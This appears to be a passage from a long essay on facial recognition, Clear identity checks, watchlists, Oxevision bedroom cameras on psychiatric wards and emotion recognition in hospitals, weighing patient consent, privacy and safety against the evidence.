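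Patients who don't want to use Clear can open an account with their own details or an activation code, or confirm their identity in person at an appointment. Joan might need one of these alternatives, since Clear requires a smartphone and a government document, and the hospital's advice for a failed selfie includes removing glasses and finding better light. Whether the choice stays fair depends on staffing. If a hospital replaces three receptionists with kiosks and leaves one person to serve everyone who declines, those patients will wait longest.

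William Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, doubts that sick and frightened people can freely agree to face scans. "New Yorkers should not have to hand over their faces to receive healthcare," he told Biometric Update. Mount Sinai's rules don't require patients to do so, but Owen's concern about pressure applies most to waiting-room kiosks and least to password resets at home.

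Adrian Gropper, a doctor and privacy advocate, makes a more serious objection. He can tolerate a photograph that stays inside one health system, but not a central biometric identity used across organisations, because it is more exposed to hacking and harder to undo. Clear has more than 36 million members, and patients may use the identity they create for Mount Sinai with other organisations that accept it, though Clear's airport lanes require a separate membership. Signing up with Clear and reusing the identity are both optional, but a patient who signs up, even just to reset a password, gives her face to a company that also serves airports and stadiums. A hospital that matched faces within its own system would avoid this, but would have to protect the face templates itself.

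New York's nurses have asked for both more security and more limits on software. According to HealthLeaders' *NYC nurses strike sees wins, some nurses say contracts fall short*, the contracts that ended their 2026 strike brought more visitor screening and weapons detection, along with the first guardrails on AI in every contract. Their union, NYSNA, has accused Mount Sinai of surveilling union members. The accusation does not concern Clear, but Mount Sinai also lets employees use Clear to reset passwords. Nurses who believe that managers watch them have reason to ask what Clear's records could show.

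### How Northwell presented its system

Northwell Health, New York State's largest healthcare provider, began introducing RightPatient's iris scanning and facial recognition in 2020. Banville and Kalodner-Martin (2024), in *Quantifiable Bodies*, studied how people involved described the project. They read eight online articles, mostly from the trade press, and coded the themes separately before comparing results. All eight promoted the technology's efficiency and its effect on care. The study did not examine Northwell's consent forms or interview patients, so it is evidence of how executives talked about consent, not of what patients were told at the desk.

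Keely Aarnes, who managed Northwell's billing and registration operations, told a trade magazine in 2019 that patients disliked the word "scan" and that staff would avoid it. Training would instead stress that the system was for patients' safety and ease of registration. Gentler wording is not deceptive in itself, and "we'd like to take your picture" is easier to follow than an explanation of face templates. But agreeing to a picture is not the same as agreeing to face matching at every visit. Patients need to hear the word "scan" if they dislike it because it tells them what the machine does.

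Northwell planned for patients to enrol once and be recognised at all its sites. That spares them paperwork, but it means nobody asks for their consent again. In November 2023, Banville and Kalodner-Martin found no public information on how to withdraw consent across the network. Northwell may have had a procedure that staff could explain in person, but a patient at home would not have known how to begin. Mount Sinai, by comparison, tells patients on its website that they can have their data deleted.

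Aarnes also described uses well beyond the desk. In 2018 she looked forward to knowing that a patient had arrived "before they've even spoken to somebody". This would require identification, with a camera searching for a match to every face that passes. She proposed analysing a patient's successive photographs for changes that might indicate illness, and said the system could warn staff about patients with a history of fraud or "drug-seeking" behaviour. Together, these plans would have used photos taken for registration for check-in, diagnosis and security. She made these remarks before the rollout, and the study does not establish which of the plans Northwell carried out.

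### Watchlists at the door

Hospitals have good reason to worry about violence. SecurityInfoWatch's *How AI Is Reshaping Healthcare Security in 2026* describes a large San Francisco hospital that averaged six assaults with injury a month in its five riskiest areas, and a hostage-taking at a Pennsylvania hospital in which a police officer died. A nurse who was punched by a visitor wants to know when he comes back. Software can recognize several hundred faces, more than a guard at a busy entrance can remember.

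*Alabama Hospital Enhances Security with Advanced Cameras, AI Tech* (Security Sales & Integration, 2025) describes a facial recognition system at Huntsville Hospital. If someone shows "traits of workplace violence" or steals, "we can just insert their photo into the system", said Zach Sledge, the hospital's security technology manager. Staff then get an alert when that person returns. The hospital has more than 1,800 cameras with AI software, which can also send alerts when someone falls, loiters or screams.

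"Traits of workplace violence" is a loose test for a hospital. Joan, confused after her operation, might hit a nurse trying to change her dressing. The nurse deserves protection, and a warning in Joan's notes would help the next shift, but treating Joan as a security threat at the entrance six months later would make no sense. A defensible list needs a rule about who goes on it, someone outside the security team to approve each entry, and an expiry date for each entry.

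256 Today's *Huntsville Hospital sees 28% drop in workplace violence* reports encouraging figures from the health system itself. Violent incidents fell by 28.3 per cent over three years, and disorderly conduct among visitors fell by 26 per cent after the introduction of a visitor management system. But the hospital improved several parts of its security during the same period, and there was no comparison hospital, so the figures don't show how much the face recognition watchlist contributed, if at all.

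The best-known American case rests on three unnamed sources. In 2021 Reuters reported that Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, used software from the Israeli company AnyVision to warn staff about people known for violence, drug fraud or using different names in the emergency room. Ynetnews carried the report as *Why a U.S. hospital and oil company turned to Israeli facial recognition*. The hospital replied that it does not publicly discuss its security programmes. AnyVision changed its name to Oosto later that year, according to Biometric Update's *AnyVision rebrands as Oosto and widens computer vision safety focus*. Oosto (2025) still named hospitals among its users when Metropolis, a company that automates parking, bought it in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Metropolis secures $1.6B to bring AI recognition platform to new verticals* lists live facial recognition among the products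 that Metropolis acquired. Nobody has publicly confirmed whether Cedars-Sinai still uses the software.

In February 2024 another supplier, Corsight AI, announced that its software was running at three hospitals in Monterrey, Mexico, owned by the Auna network. It said the software used one list to control who could enter restricted areas, such as infant care units, and another to alert guards to known threats. Controlling entry is easier to defend because it mainly affects staff, whom the hospital can inform and offer a badge instead. Corsight quoted its own sales manager and the head of the security contractor, but nobody from Auna. Neither Corsight nor Auna appears to have published results since, so it is unclear whether the system is still running or has ever stopped an attack.

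A hospital cannot rely on consent for a watchlist, since the people on it would refuse. The software must also examine every passing face to find the few that match, so it processes Joan's face even though she has done nothing. The hospital therefore has to justify a watchlist by showing that the danger is serious, that the system reduces it and that milder measures would not be enough. It can still tell people that the system is in use. Huntsville's manager described his system to a television station, and a sign at the door would reveal no more than he did. Cedars-Sinai's silence is harder to justify, since it leaves patients unable to challenge a mistake.

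Directing lost or wandering patients, an identification use mentioned in Healthcare Facilities Today's *How Facial Recognition Technology Works for Hospitals*, avoids much of this trouble. If Joan tended to wander, staff could ask her while she was lucid, or consult her daughter, and enrol her face for the length of her stay. The cameras would still have to examine other people's faces to find hers, but the hospital could run the search only when she was missing.

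### How many alerts would be right

A watchlist system can be right about almost every person it scans and still be wrong in nearly every alert. Suppose, using illustrative figures rather than data from any hospital, that 5,000 people a day pass the cameras and one person on the list comes in each week. The software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the people who pass and detects listed people 90 per cent of the time.

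- False alerts: 5,000 × 7 × 0.001 = 35 a week
- True alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 a week
- Share of alerts that are right: 0.9 ÷ 35.9 = 2.5 per cent, or about one in forty

Guards who have checked thirty-nine innocent people may not look closely at the fortieth. The hospital could raise the matching threshold. If that cut false alerts to 0.01 per cent and detection to 70 per cent, the hospital would get 3.5 false alerts and 0.7 true ones a week, so one alert in six would be right. The software would also miss three in ten visits by listed people.

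Shortening a hospital's watchlist reduces false alerts. If a single comparison produces a false match one time in a million, a list of 1,000 people triggers a false alert for about 0.1 per cent of passers-by, and a list of 100 for about 0.01 per cent. Removing 900 old or trivial entries from the longer list would therefore cut false alerts by nine tenths, without missing more of the people still listed. Adding every shoplifter and awkward visitor makes the system worse at catching violent people.

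The 35 false alerts would not be spread evenly across the 35,000 visits. A false match depends on resemblance, so a man who looks like someone on the list and comes in for dialysis three times a week could trigger false alerts repeatedly. NIST's tests found very different false match rates between groups, so most false alerts could also fall on patients of one ethnic background. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, are concerned that errors and biased lists in private watchlist systems can affect who gets into places that function as public spaces.

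### What an alert means for someone who needs emergency care

Unlike a shop, which can turn a suspected thief away, an American emergency department has to stabilise patients even if they have no money or insurance. It may not refuse care even to a known fraudster, according to Biometric Update's summary of the lawyers' advice. Staff can properly use an alert only to change how they receive the patient, for instance by having a guard stand nearby while a nurse begins the assessment.

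Patients could still be harmed. A guard who stops a man with chest pain to compare his face with a photograph delays his care by minutes. An alert about drug fraud may be worse, because it can influence the clinician. If the software mistakes a woman with a kidney stone for someone who forged prescriptions, the doctor may doubt her pain and withhold a painkiller, and she won't know why. Even a correct alert is weak evidence about today's illness, since people who once lied to get opioids also get kidney stones. Hospitals could reduce the risk by sending alerts only to security staff, having a person confirm each match before anyone approaches the patient, and keeping drug-related entries off the list.

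Some patients might stay away. Nearly half of likely undocumented immigrants said in a KFF/New York Times survey that they or a relative had avoided care since January 2025 because of immigration concerns. The survey was about immigration enforcement, not cameras, so it does not measure how many more people a watchlist would keep away. Owen expects identity checks to deepen the fear even when a hospital promises not to involve police. Lists of people who use different names, as Cedars-Sinai reportedly kept, seem especially likely to do so. Such a list might flag a woman hiding from a violent husband as well as someone committing fraud. A hospital can count assaults but not the people who stayed away, so it could easily conclude that its watchlist had done no harm.

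Less intrusive measures can meet part of the need. Biometric Update's *HID debuts cloud‑based visitor verification system for healthcare* describes software that scans visitors' identity documents, checks them against a watchlist and links each visitor to a patient and a room. Visitors at least know they are being checked, though a false document could defeat the check. Mount Sinai's *Secure Check-In Process* describes document checks and "real-time screening" already in use at its seven hospitals, and does not mention face recognition. Mount Sinai says that it will never require Clear for entry.

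Weapons detectors need not identify anyone. In September 2026 the University of Alberta Hospital in Edmonton began asking everyone who enters its emergency department to walk through one, according to Alberta Health Services' *Weapons detection system installed at University of Alberta Hospital Emergency Department* (2026). A detector can find a knife on someone the hospital has never seen before, which a watchlist cannot do, but it will not stop an unarmed man who has hit a nurse before. Screening can also keep people out, since Alberta Health Services refuses entry to the emergency department at the city's Royal Alexandra Hospital to people who decline it. It makes exceptions, such as when the patient is a child or needs a relative's help to communicate, and staff then escort the person who declined. Everyone entering knows what the detector is for and can object to a member of staff.

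## The case for asking each patient first

Staff on many English psychiatric wards have used a camera system called Oxevision in patients' bedrooms without asking the patients. It measures pulse and breathing and detects where in the room a patient is. Oxevision does not identify faces or infer emotions, but it is still the best test of the argument for asking each patient first, because a public inquiry, an ombudsman and the hospitals' own policies have recorded in unusual detail how staff used it without individual consent.

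### What the camera records and who sees it

Oxehealth, the company that developed Oxevision, began in 2012 as an offshoot of Oxford University's Institute of Biomedical Engineering, according to Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?*. *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026) reports that the company first marketed the technology for police and prison use. By 2022 it supplied about half of England's 54 mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals. In 2025 the company renamed both itself and the product LIO.

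Zephan Trent, a director of the Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust, gave the fullest public account of the system in use to the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. The trust began a pilot in April 2020. According to the inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025), each bedroom has a wall unit with a camera and infrared lights, and staff use a screen in the nurses' station or tablets carried around the ward.

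Before measuring a patient's pulse and breathing, a staff member opens a live, clear video of the bedroom for up to 15 seconds. The system also raises alerts, for example when a patient gets out of bed, stands in the doorway, spends more than three minutes in the bathroom or has someone else in the room. An alert opens a live, blurred view, also for up to 15 seconds. Staff at Rotherham Doncaster and South Humber NHS Foundation Trust can also replay a blurred clip covering up to five minutes before and after the latest alert, according to the trust's *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy*.

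The 15-second limit applies only to what staff can watch live. The camera records continuously, and the system deletes the clear video after 24 hours unless the trust asks for a copy to investigate an incident. Laura Cozens, the company's head of patient safety, told the inquiry that filming a patient all day and night was "possibly" a very significant invasion of privacy. A patient told only about the 15-second limit would not know that the camera films her all night.

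Patients could also easily overestimate what the camera does. Oxevision measures pulse or breathing rate only when staff request it. It raises no alarm if either rate is too high or too low, or even if it can no longer detect a pulse or breathing. A patient who accepts the camera because she believes it will summon help if she stops breathing has agreed on the basis of a mistake, and staff need to correct that mistake if they want her consent to be valid.

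### What staff were told and what the logs show

The Essex trust told staff that the camera could assist their checks on patients but not replace them. Patients on the lowest level of enhanced observation get at least four checks an hour, at unpredictable intervals. Even at night, staff are supposed to go to the bedroom door and make sure the patient is safe. They may reset an alert only after seeing the patient in person.

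The trust's usage report from July 2024 raises doubts about whether staff followed these rules. On one 18-bed women's ward, staff opened the clear video 35,665 times in a month and obtained 9,413 readings, about one for every four attempts. On the busiest day they opened it 2,219 times, including 1,676 times between 8 am and 8 pm. If every bed was full, that was nearly eight views per patient per hour, about twice the minimum for someone on enhanced observation.

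Failed readings explain some of the extra viewing, because the software cannot measure a moving patient and staff may try again. But nothing in the system stopped staff from repeatedly reopening the video to watch somebody. Trent could not tell from the report which explanation was right, and he accepted that misuse was a real possibility. In May 2025 the trust rewrote its policy to explicitly prohibit such extra viewing.

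The alert figures are also hard to reconcile with the rules. The same ward had between 159 and 269 alerts a day, and staff reset most of them within 15 seconds on every day of the month. A nurse already standing outside the room could check a patient that quickly, but there probably wasn't one there for most of the alerts.

These figures matter for consent as well as safety, because a leaflet can describe the policy accurately and still mislead a patient about how often staff will look at her.

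### How the dispute developed

The first public complaint came from a 12-bed women's ward run by the Camden and Islington trust in London, which was trying out the system during the pandemic. After the press reported the complaint in December 2021, the trust conceded that the patients' concerns were valid. Its staff had not explained the system consistently and disagreed about whether patients could opt out. A few patients strongly opposed the camera, but some staff considered it part of standard observation, which patients cannot decline.

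The case led the National Mental Health and Learning Disability Nurse Directors Forum to write guidance, dated September 2022, that described two models of consent and recommended neither. Under "explicit consent", a patient opts in on admission and can change her mind later. Under "implicit consent", the hospital opts everyone in, and a patient who objects must persuade the clinician in charge of her care to turn the system off. Most trusts with the system used some version of the implicit model.

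Implicit consent in this sense is weaker than an ordinary opt-out, because an objection doesn't stop the monitoring. It also differs from the implied consent a patient gives by holding out her arm for a blood pressure cuff, because under this model she has only arrived on the ward. The guidance still called for staff to keep reminding patients about the system, and it credits its views on consent largely to the patients' and carers' representatives in the working group. The group also included the company's UK managing director, though the others left him out of some sensitive discussions.

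Patients who opposed the cameras formed a campaign, Stop Oxevision. With the support of the National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a mental health charity led by people with experience of services, they wrote an open letter asking NHS England and every mental health trust to halt the rollout pending an independent review of its legality and risks. In *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), the charity Rethink Mental Illness accepted that some people might prefer a camera to being woken, but wanted trusts to use it only with regular, specific consent.

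In its principles of February 2025, NHS England largely agreed with Rethink. Whether a technology is the least restrictive option is only part of the test. Staff should always seek consent from a patient who has capacity, and no ward may use the technology as a "blanket approach" for everyone. A patient who regains capacity must get the chance to decide for herself. The care plan should explain why staff are using the system and how to withdraw consent, and the patient should get a copy.

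NSUN called the principles "vague and disappointing" because trusts did not have to follow them. Rethink called for trusts to stop using Oxevision until they could show they were applying the principles. The Essex trust showed that it was fair to worry about whether wards would follow them in practice. Trent told the inquiry in October 2025 that staff now actively sought consent, according to the BBC's *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system*. But Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) reports that a 2025 review of the trust's consent process offered only "limited assurance".

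In spring 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the NHS, partly upheld a complaint against Essex from a patient it called Miss B, who had entered hospital in 2021. The trust had not asked for her consent, had not explained the system properly and had refused to turn the camera off when she asked. The ombudsman found that this worsened her anxiety and fear, and told the trust to pay her £925. NHS England then instructed every mental health trust to review its use of such systems. The Essex board considered suspending Oxevision, but chose to keep it and leave each camera off until the patient gives informed consent.

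The inquiry has gone beyond consent to ask whether hospitals should use the system at all. In July 2026 it heard from two Oxford statisticians it had asked to appraise 45 papers on Oxevision (Lampard Inquiry, 2026). In September NSUN's *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* called for an immediate end to the system's use in all settings. On 20 October lawyers for bereaved families asked the inquiry to recommend suspending the cameras across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. The chair, Baroness Lampard, had said she would make early recommendations on anything that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety" (quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*). Her final recommendations are not expected before 2027.

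### Why campaigners want specific and continuing consent

The Stop Oxevision campaign regards watching psychiatric patients in their bedrooms as a restrictive practice, a term that also covers restraint and seclusion. Patients may have lost control over when they eat, go out and see their families, and the bedroom is often the only private place they have left. The Restraint Reduction Network and the British Institute of Human Rights take the same view of surveillance. Staff have to justify a restriction for the particular person it affects, and they skip that step when cameras run in every room by default.

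The campaign asks for consent that is specific, individual, informed and ongoing. Agreeing to come into hospital is not agreeing to a camera, and one patient's comfort with it does not mean the next patient will be comfortable. To give informed consent, a patient needs to know about the footage as well as the pulse readings, including who can obtain the footage after an incident. Consent must be ongoing because a camera that reassures her in the first week may become a burden by the fourth, and she should be able to have it turned off without having to argue for it.

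In-person checks are intrusive too, but the campaign points out that the patient can tell when they happen. A nurse knocks before coming in, but a patient under a camera cannot know when somebody is looking. For someone whose illness includes a fear of being spied on, that uncertainty may be worse than an in-person check. Sophie Alderman, who feared cameras, died by suicide in an Essex hospital in August 2022. Her mother, Tammy Smith, says there was no clear record that Alderman understood the camera or consented to it, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

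The open letter accepts that surveillance might sometimes be the least restrictive option for a patient who understands it and agrees. The campaign has since moved towards ending video surveillance on psychiatric wards. Rachel Harger, its solicitor, told Williamson that "consent is not a cure-all". She argues that a patient can give meaningful consent only to something clinically justified, so asking permission to film someone around the clock for no good reason is a formality.

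Harger is right that consent cannot make a useless measure useful, and the [review of research that NHS England commissioned] found no support for using these technologies to improve safety. But her argument is about whether hospitals should offer the camera, not whether a patient may accept it. A patient who sleeps better because nobody comes in has her own reason to say yes, even if the camera doesn't make the ward safer.

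### Undisturbed sleep and the duty to keep patients alive

Staff already check psychiatric patients day and night, often several times an hour, and sometimes leave a bedroom door open to keep the patient in continuous view. Supporters of Oxevision therefore compare its camera with a torch and an opening door rather than with an undisturbed room. In a review released by North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust (2025), the trust's staff said that patients slept better and had more privacy because nobody had to enter the bedroom every 15 minutes.

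The benefit to patients' sleep depends on how far staff let the camera replace a visit. Essex expects a nurse to go to the door at night, so the patient avoids having her pulse taken by hand but may still be disturbed. RDaSH's policy makes in-person checks the normal practice and requires staff to record a reason whenever they use the camera instead. Patients gain less sleep than the system's supporters suggest if staff follow these rules closely. If staff do not, patients sleep more but get the remote care the rules were meant to prevent.

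The more serious argument against individual consent is that it removes protection from some of the people who need it most, because a patient who is planning to harm herself has a reason to refuse the camera. The nurse directors count 1,109 suicides among psychiatric inpatients in the UK between 2009 and 2019, about a hundred a year, and report that the rate has not fallen since 2017. Staff cannot reliably identify who needs watching, since some patients cannot predict their own impulses or will not disclose them.

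The company says that Oxevision flagged 1,371 incidents of self-harm, most of them involving ligatures, on Essex wards alone. Early warning may have saved lives, but the figure has no comparison showing how many of these patients staff would have found anyway. An alert also helps only if somebody responds. Elise Sebastian, who was 16, died after staff in an Essex unit muted the system and left her alone for 28 minutes, although she was supposed to have one-to-one care.

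Hospitals already accept that some parts of a ward are too private to film, even when filming might prevent a death. Trent described bathrooms as a known risk area, yet the camera does not film inside them, and staff go to the door when a patient has been in the bathroom for a long time. The same reasoning can apply to the bedroom of a patient who objects, provided that staff check on her in person as often as her risk requires.

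Letting each patient choose creates a practical risk. The nurse directors warn that staff may forget which rooms have the camera off, especially after a change of shift, and assume that the system is watching a patient when it is not. They advise against using it in only some of a ward's bedrooms. But staff already have to remember which patients need checking hourly, which need it every 15 minutes and which must never be alone, and a ward that cannot keep track of which cameras are on would struggle with that too.

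### Whether a detained patient can freely refuse

The Mental Health Act 1983 allows hospitals to detain people and, within limits, to treat their mental disorder without consent. But a detained patient may still have the capacity to make other decisions, and may fully understand what a camera does.

National guidance treats a patient's refusal inconsistently. The CQC's guide of August 2025 tells inspectors to look for consent or a best-interests assessment when patients are not detained. For detained patients, it tells them to check whether the hospital is following the principles of the Act's code of practice and "considering patients' views", which a hospital can do and still disregard those views. NHS England's principles do not make this distinction and require either consent, from the patient or someone with legal authority to act for her, or a best-interests decision, which is available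 only if she lacks capacity. On that reading, a capable patient's refusal should settle the matter even if she is detained. Inspectors therefore apply a looser test to detained patients than the NHS sets for its own hospitals, although these patients have the least power to object.

A right to refuse may also be hard to use. The team that asks about the camera usually helps decide when the patient can go out, how closely staff watch her and when she can go home. She may reasonably fear that refusing will look like a symptom or a lack of cooperation. In Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, one patient, Ellie, said that when she protested against the camera, staff told her she had "no choice" and treated her as unreasonably difficult.

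The North Staffordshire figures show that patients there rarely refused when staff asked. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the trust's psychiatric intensive care unit admitted 39 people. Twenty-two consented, one refused, and staff judged that 16 lacked capacity. On its ward for older people, two of 27 patients consented, 24 lacked capacity, none refused, and the trust had no answer recorded for the other.

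Only one of the 25 patients who had capacity and gave an answer refused. Most may have been content with the camera or may not have felt able to say no, and the count doesn't show which. Asking also left most cases undecided, because 40 of the 66 patients lacked capacity. Their protection depended on the quality of the best-interests decisions, which the trust had difficulty finding in patients' notes.

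The way hospitals ask could make refusal easier. If the camera stays off until the patient agrees, she can refuse by doing nothing instead of having to challenge the staff who look after her. An independent advocate could explain the choice, and staff could say at the outset what they would do instead. If the alternative is a nurse at the door every 15 minutes, the patient can weigh that against the camera, provided it isn't made to sound like a punishment.

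### What trusts do when a patient says no

Trusts with the same equipment have given patients very different amounts of control. The table compares what happens on admission with what happens when a patient who has capacity objects.

| Trust | On admission | If a capable patient objects |
|---|---|---|
| Essex, before opt-in | Staff assumed consent | Staff refused Miss B's request to switch the camera off |
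| Essex, since 2026 | Camera stays off until the patient gives informed consent | Camera stays off |
| RDaSH, earlier policy | Camera on as standard | Staff noted the objection but did not act on it "at this stage" |
| RDaSH, August 2026 | Camera stays off until the patient gives explicit consent | Staff may not use the camera and must consider alternatives |
| North Staffordshire | Staff ask the patient | Staff switch the camera off, but the clinical team may discuss using it in her best interests |

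RDaSH has changed its policy the most. Stop Oxevision's open letter quoted the trust's earlier policy as an example of what was wrong with the system, but its August 2026 policy is among the most protective. Staff must explain to the patient what the camera records, how long the trust keeps the data and when her privacy may suffer. They also ask whether she wants to be told afterwards if someone saw her at a private moment. If she is undressed or praying, staff must end the observation unless they see a risk. The clinical team reviews the decision every week, and temporary staff who cannot get the training may not use the system.

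The policy could still put pressure on patients to agree. Staff may not use the camera against a patient's wishes "unless concerns arise regarding the patient's decision-making capacity", and those concerns are more likely to arise when she refuses than when she agrees. Refusing may therefore lead to an assessment, and staff may not question a patient who agrees without understanding. They could avoid this by applying the same standard of understanding to both answers.

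Under the RDaSH policy, staff switch the camera off if a patient withdraws her consent, but the trust keeps what is already in her health record because it holds that data on [legal grounds other than consent]. The policy tells staff to explain this when she withdraws, but doesn't list it among the things to explain before the camera goes on. A patient who learns it only when she withdraws may feel misled.

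North Staffordshire's process is the least clear. According to its review, staff turn the device off if a patient does not consent, but the clinical team can discuss using it in her best interests, for example to monitor her vital signs. That route is meant for patients who lack capacity. If the team used it to overrule a patient who has capacity, her refusal would not be final.

### Cameras and remote nurses in US hospitals

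In the United States, cameras in ordinary hospital rooms let nurses elsewhere watch patients and direct the staff at the bedside. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a typical shift for Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real ones. A "virtual nurse" interrupts her with an alert and sends her to a patient at risk of falling. Susan never learns the virtual nurse's name or location.

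Unlike an Oxevision reading, this kind of monitoring can involve a person watching the room from outside the hospital. If the nurse at the bedside does not know who is watching, she cannot tell the patient. The benefit is also easier to explain than that of a pulse reading on a psychiatric ward, because a patient who has already fallen can see why someone might want to watch him get out of bed. Staff could tell him who is watching and when, and offer a bed alarm if he would rather not be on camera.

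## The case against inferring patients' emotions

Some critics think hospitals should not offer emotion recognition at all, or should offer it only for a few narrow purposes, even to patients who would consent. In its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, called for a ban in every setting. In *Emotional privacy* (2026), a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden University, Alexandra Prégent accepts some uses but argues that a person's consent rarely justifies them on its own.

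Both cover more than the face. Emotion AI, as researchers often call it, can even use a patient's typing or the way she carries her phone. Measuring Joan's pulse with a wall camera is outside this dispute until software interprets a fast pulse as anxiety.

### Choosing which feelings to show

Suppose Joan's daughter visits on the fourth day. Joan is afraid that she will end up in a care home, but she smiles and says the food is good. The next morning she tells a nurse she trusts how frightened she is. Joan is using what Prégent calls emotional privacy, the ability to manage how easily other people can read her feelings.

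If Joan tries to hide her feelings and her daughter notices her hands shaking, her daughter has not wronged her. Prégent separates "actual" emotional privacy, which Joan loses whenever somebody sees a feeling she meant to hide, from "standing" emotional privacy, which she keeps as long as she can still hide, hint at or confide her feelings. On this account, a person's moral right to emotional privacy is violated only when that ability is defeated. The ability matters because people use it to decide how they come across, to keep their roles apart (Joan is a mother as well as a patient) and to get through occasions that depend on composure, such as a formal apology.

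Emotion recognition, by design, threatens patients' ability to hide their feelings. Prégent reports that engineers worried from the early days that people could "conceal their true feelings". Signals such as heart rate and skin conductance appeal to developers partly because people cannot easily control them. A patient who hides her feelings behind a smile may be sending her daughter a message, but a developer would treat that smile as a source of error.

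Defenders of face analysis can point out that nurses already read patients' faces, for example when they notice a wince. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg made the same point about street cameras. He argued that if a person who watches the street from her window does not violate anyone's privacy, critics have to show what the camera does differently. Prégent replies that a human observer guesses from context, can be wrong and can change her mind. The patient can correct the nurse, and the nurse can tactfully pretend not to have seen. Software classifies the patient continuously, and she has no part in the result. Prégent compares the change to that of the mobile phone, which improved step by step until it was a pocket computer on which calls were a minor feature.

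The comparison has a weakness, which she partly concedes. People usually can't say when such a threshold was crossed, and she assumes that the perfect software she imagines has crossed it. Real systems on wards are harder to classify. A three-second pain scan with the nurse at the bedside looks much more like the nurse's glance than like a camera that scores Joan's mood all day.

Doctors also routinely use tests to learn things that patients have not told them. A blood test can reveal drinking that a patient has denied, and few people think the test wrongs him if he agreed to it. Prégent's account suggests a difference, since people communicate with smiles and not with liver enzymes, and a smile stops working as a message once everyone can tell what the person really feels. That explains why emotions are different when a patient is with visitors, but it is less persuasive when she has sought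 a consultation to find out what is wrong.

### Why agreement may not be enough

Prégent illustrates the limits of consent with an imagined surgeon, Marie, who is in the middle of a custody dispute. Her hospital monitors staff for fitness to operate, and Marie has formally accepted this. One morning, in front of her colleagues, a screen displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" and the system locks her out of signing pre-operative orders. Marie agreed to be monitored as a surgeon, but the software cannot assess her emotions at work without also picking up those from her life as a mother and divorcee.

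A patient who lets a clinic track her mood for signs of depression has agreed to that one purpose, but the software will also register that she is bored with her therapist, angry with her husband and attracted to a man on the ward. Consent normally covers particular disclosures to particular people, but she would be giving up the ability to decide from moment to moment what to disclose.

Prégent therefore asks how much a given activity depends on people managing what they show. Managing it hardly matters at an airport checkpoint, so a traveller might validly agree to a brief emotional scan in return for a shorter queue. Where it is essential to the activity, she thinks individual consent cannot be enough, because other people lose something too. She does not apply the test to psychotherapy, but a patient's consent seems clearly insufficient there, because therapy depends on the patient learning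 over months what she can bear to say and to whom. A therapist who could already read her emotions on a screen would not be doing psychotherapy.

Her argument would still allow some uses, because she thinks weightier reasons can override the right if someone justifies the intrusion and no gentler method would work. Her example of a desirable use is residential dementia care, where software might detect growing distress in people who can no longer reliably say that they are in pain or afraid. An app such as PainChek would probably meet these conditions.

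Whether a patient's consent should count for more than this depends on what rights are for. Prégent holds that a right protects a person's interests, and that in this case other people share those interests. She also describes a rival view, that a right gives its holder control, including the power to waive it. Someone who holds that view will find it strange to protect a capable adult's emotional privacy by refusing her a tool she wants. The harm to others is also hard to see in a single case. If everyone's phone scored other people's sincerity, public apologies might well stop working, but one patient's mood tracker would not have that effect.

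### When the label replaces the patient's account

Another worry is that staff will stop listening to patients. Suppose Joan tells the doctor she is only tired, but her chart already shows "low mood, 81%". The doctor on the next shift will see the percentage but not what Joan said, because nobody wrote it down.

*Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* (Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues, 2024) analysed written answers from 395 US adults about how emotion AI might affect them as patients. Some expected it to reduce or remove their voice in their own care and their contact with clinicians. Others feared biased diagnoses or a false alarm about self-harm. These are expectations rather than experiences, and many of the same people also described benefits.

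The way developers describe patients gives some reason for concern. *Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary* (Karizat, Vinson and colleagues, 2024) examines 58 US patent applications for systems that monitor or detect emotions and mental health conditions. The inventors present their systems as solutions to inaccurate data, poor care, poor communication between patients and clinicians, trouble regulating emotions, and harms they attribute to mental illness. According to the paper, the applications portray people with mental health conditions as unpredictable and unable to act for themselves, and treat mental illness as a propensity for crime. The proposed remedies lean towards intensive surveillance and changing patients' behaviour without regard to their circumstances. A designer who sees patients this way is unlikely to give much weight to a patient who disputes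 the software's result.

A patent application is weak evidence of what happens on a ward, though. It may never become a patent, let alone a product, and US law does not require inventors to prove that the invention works. Applicants also have to present a problem worth solving, which probably encourages them to dwell on what patients get wrong. Karizat and colleagues use a method they call ethical speculation, in which they imagine the future that the documents describe and look for harms in it. Two of them, Karizat and Nazanin Andalibi, also worked on the survey, so the two studies are not independent.

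A more basic reason to prefer the patient's account is that emotion software, like the pain software, learns to predict a label and does not measure the feeling separately. If the labels came from people's own reports, a doctor who believes the software instead of Joan is trusting an estimate of what she would say over what she has just said.

Clinicians could guard against this without giving up the software. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care*, Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 102 people: adolescents (most with conditions such as autism or anxiety), their caregivers, clinicians, developers, and scholars of ethics, law and policy. They propose that patient and clinician agree on a plan before any monitoring starts, covering what the software will measure, what result will prompt action and what happens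 when the patient disagrees with it. A man with bipolar disorder might agree that three nights of little sleep will prompt a phone call. If he explains that he has a new baby, the team notes this and waits. The plan makes his account part of the decision, but it only works if the clinic has time to call.

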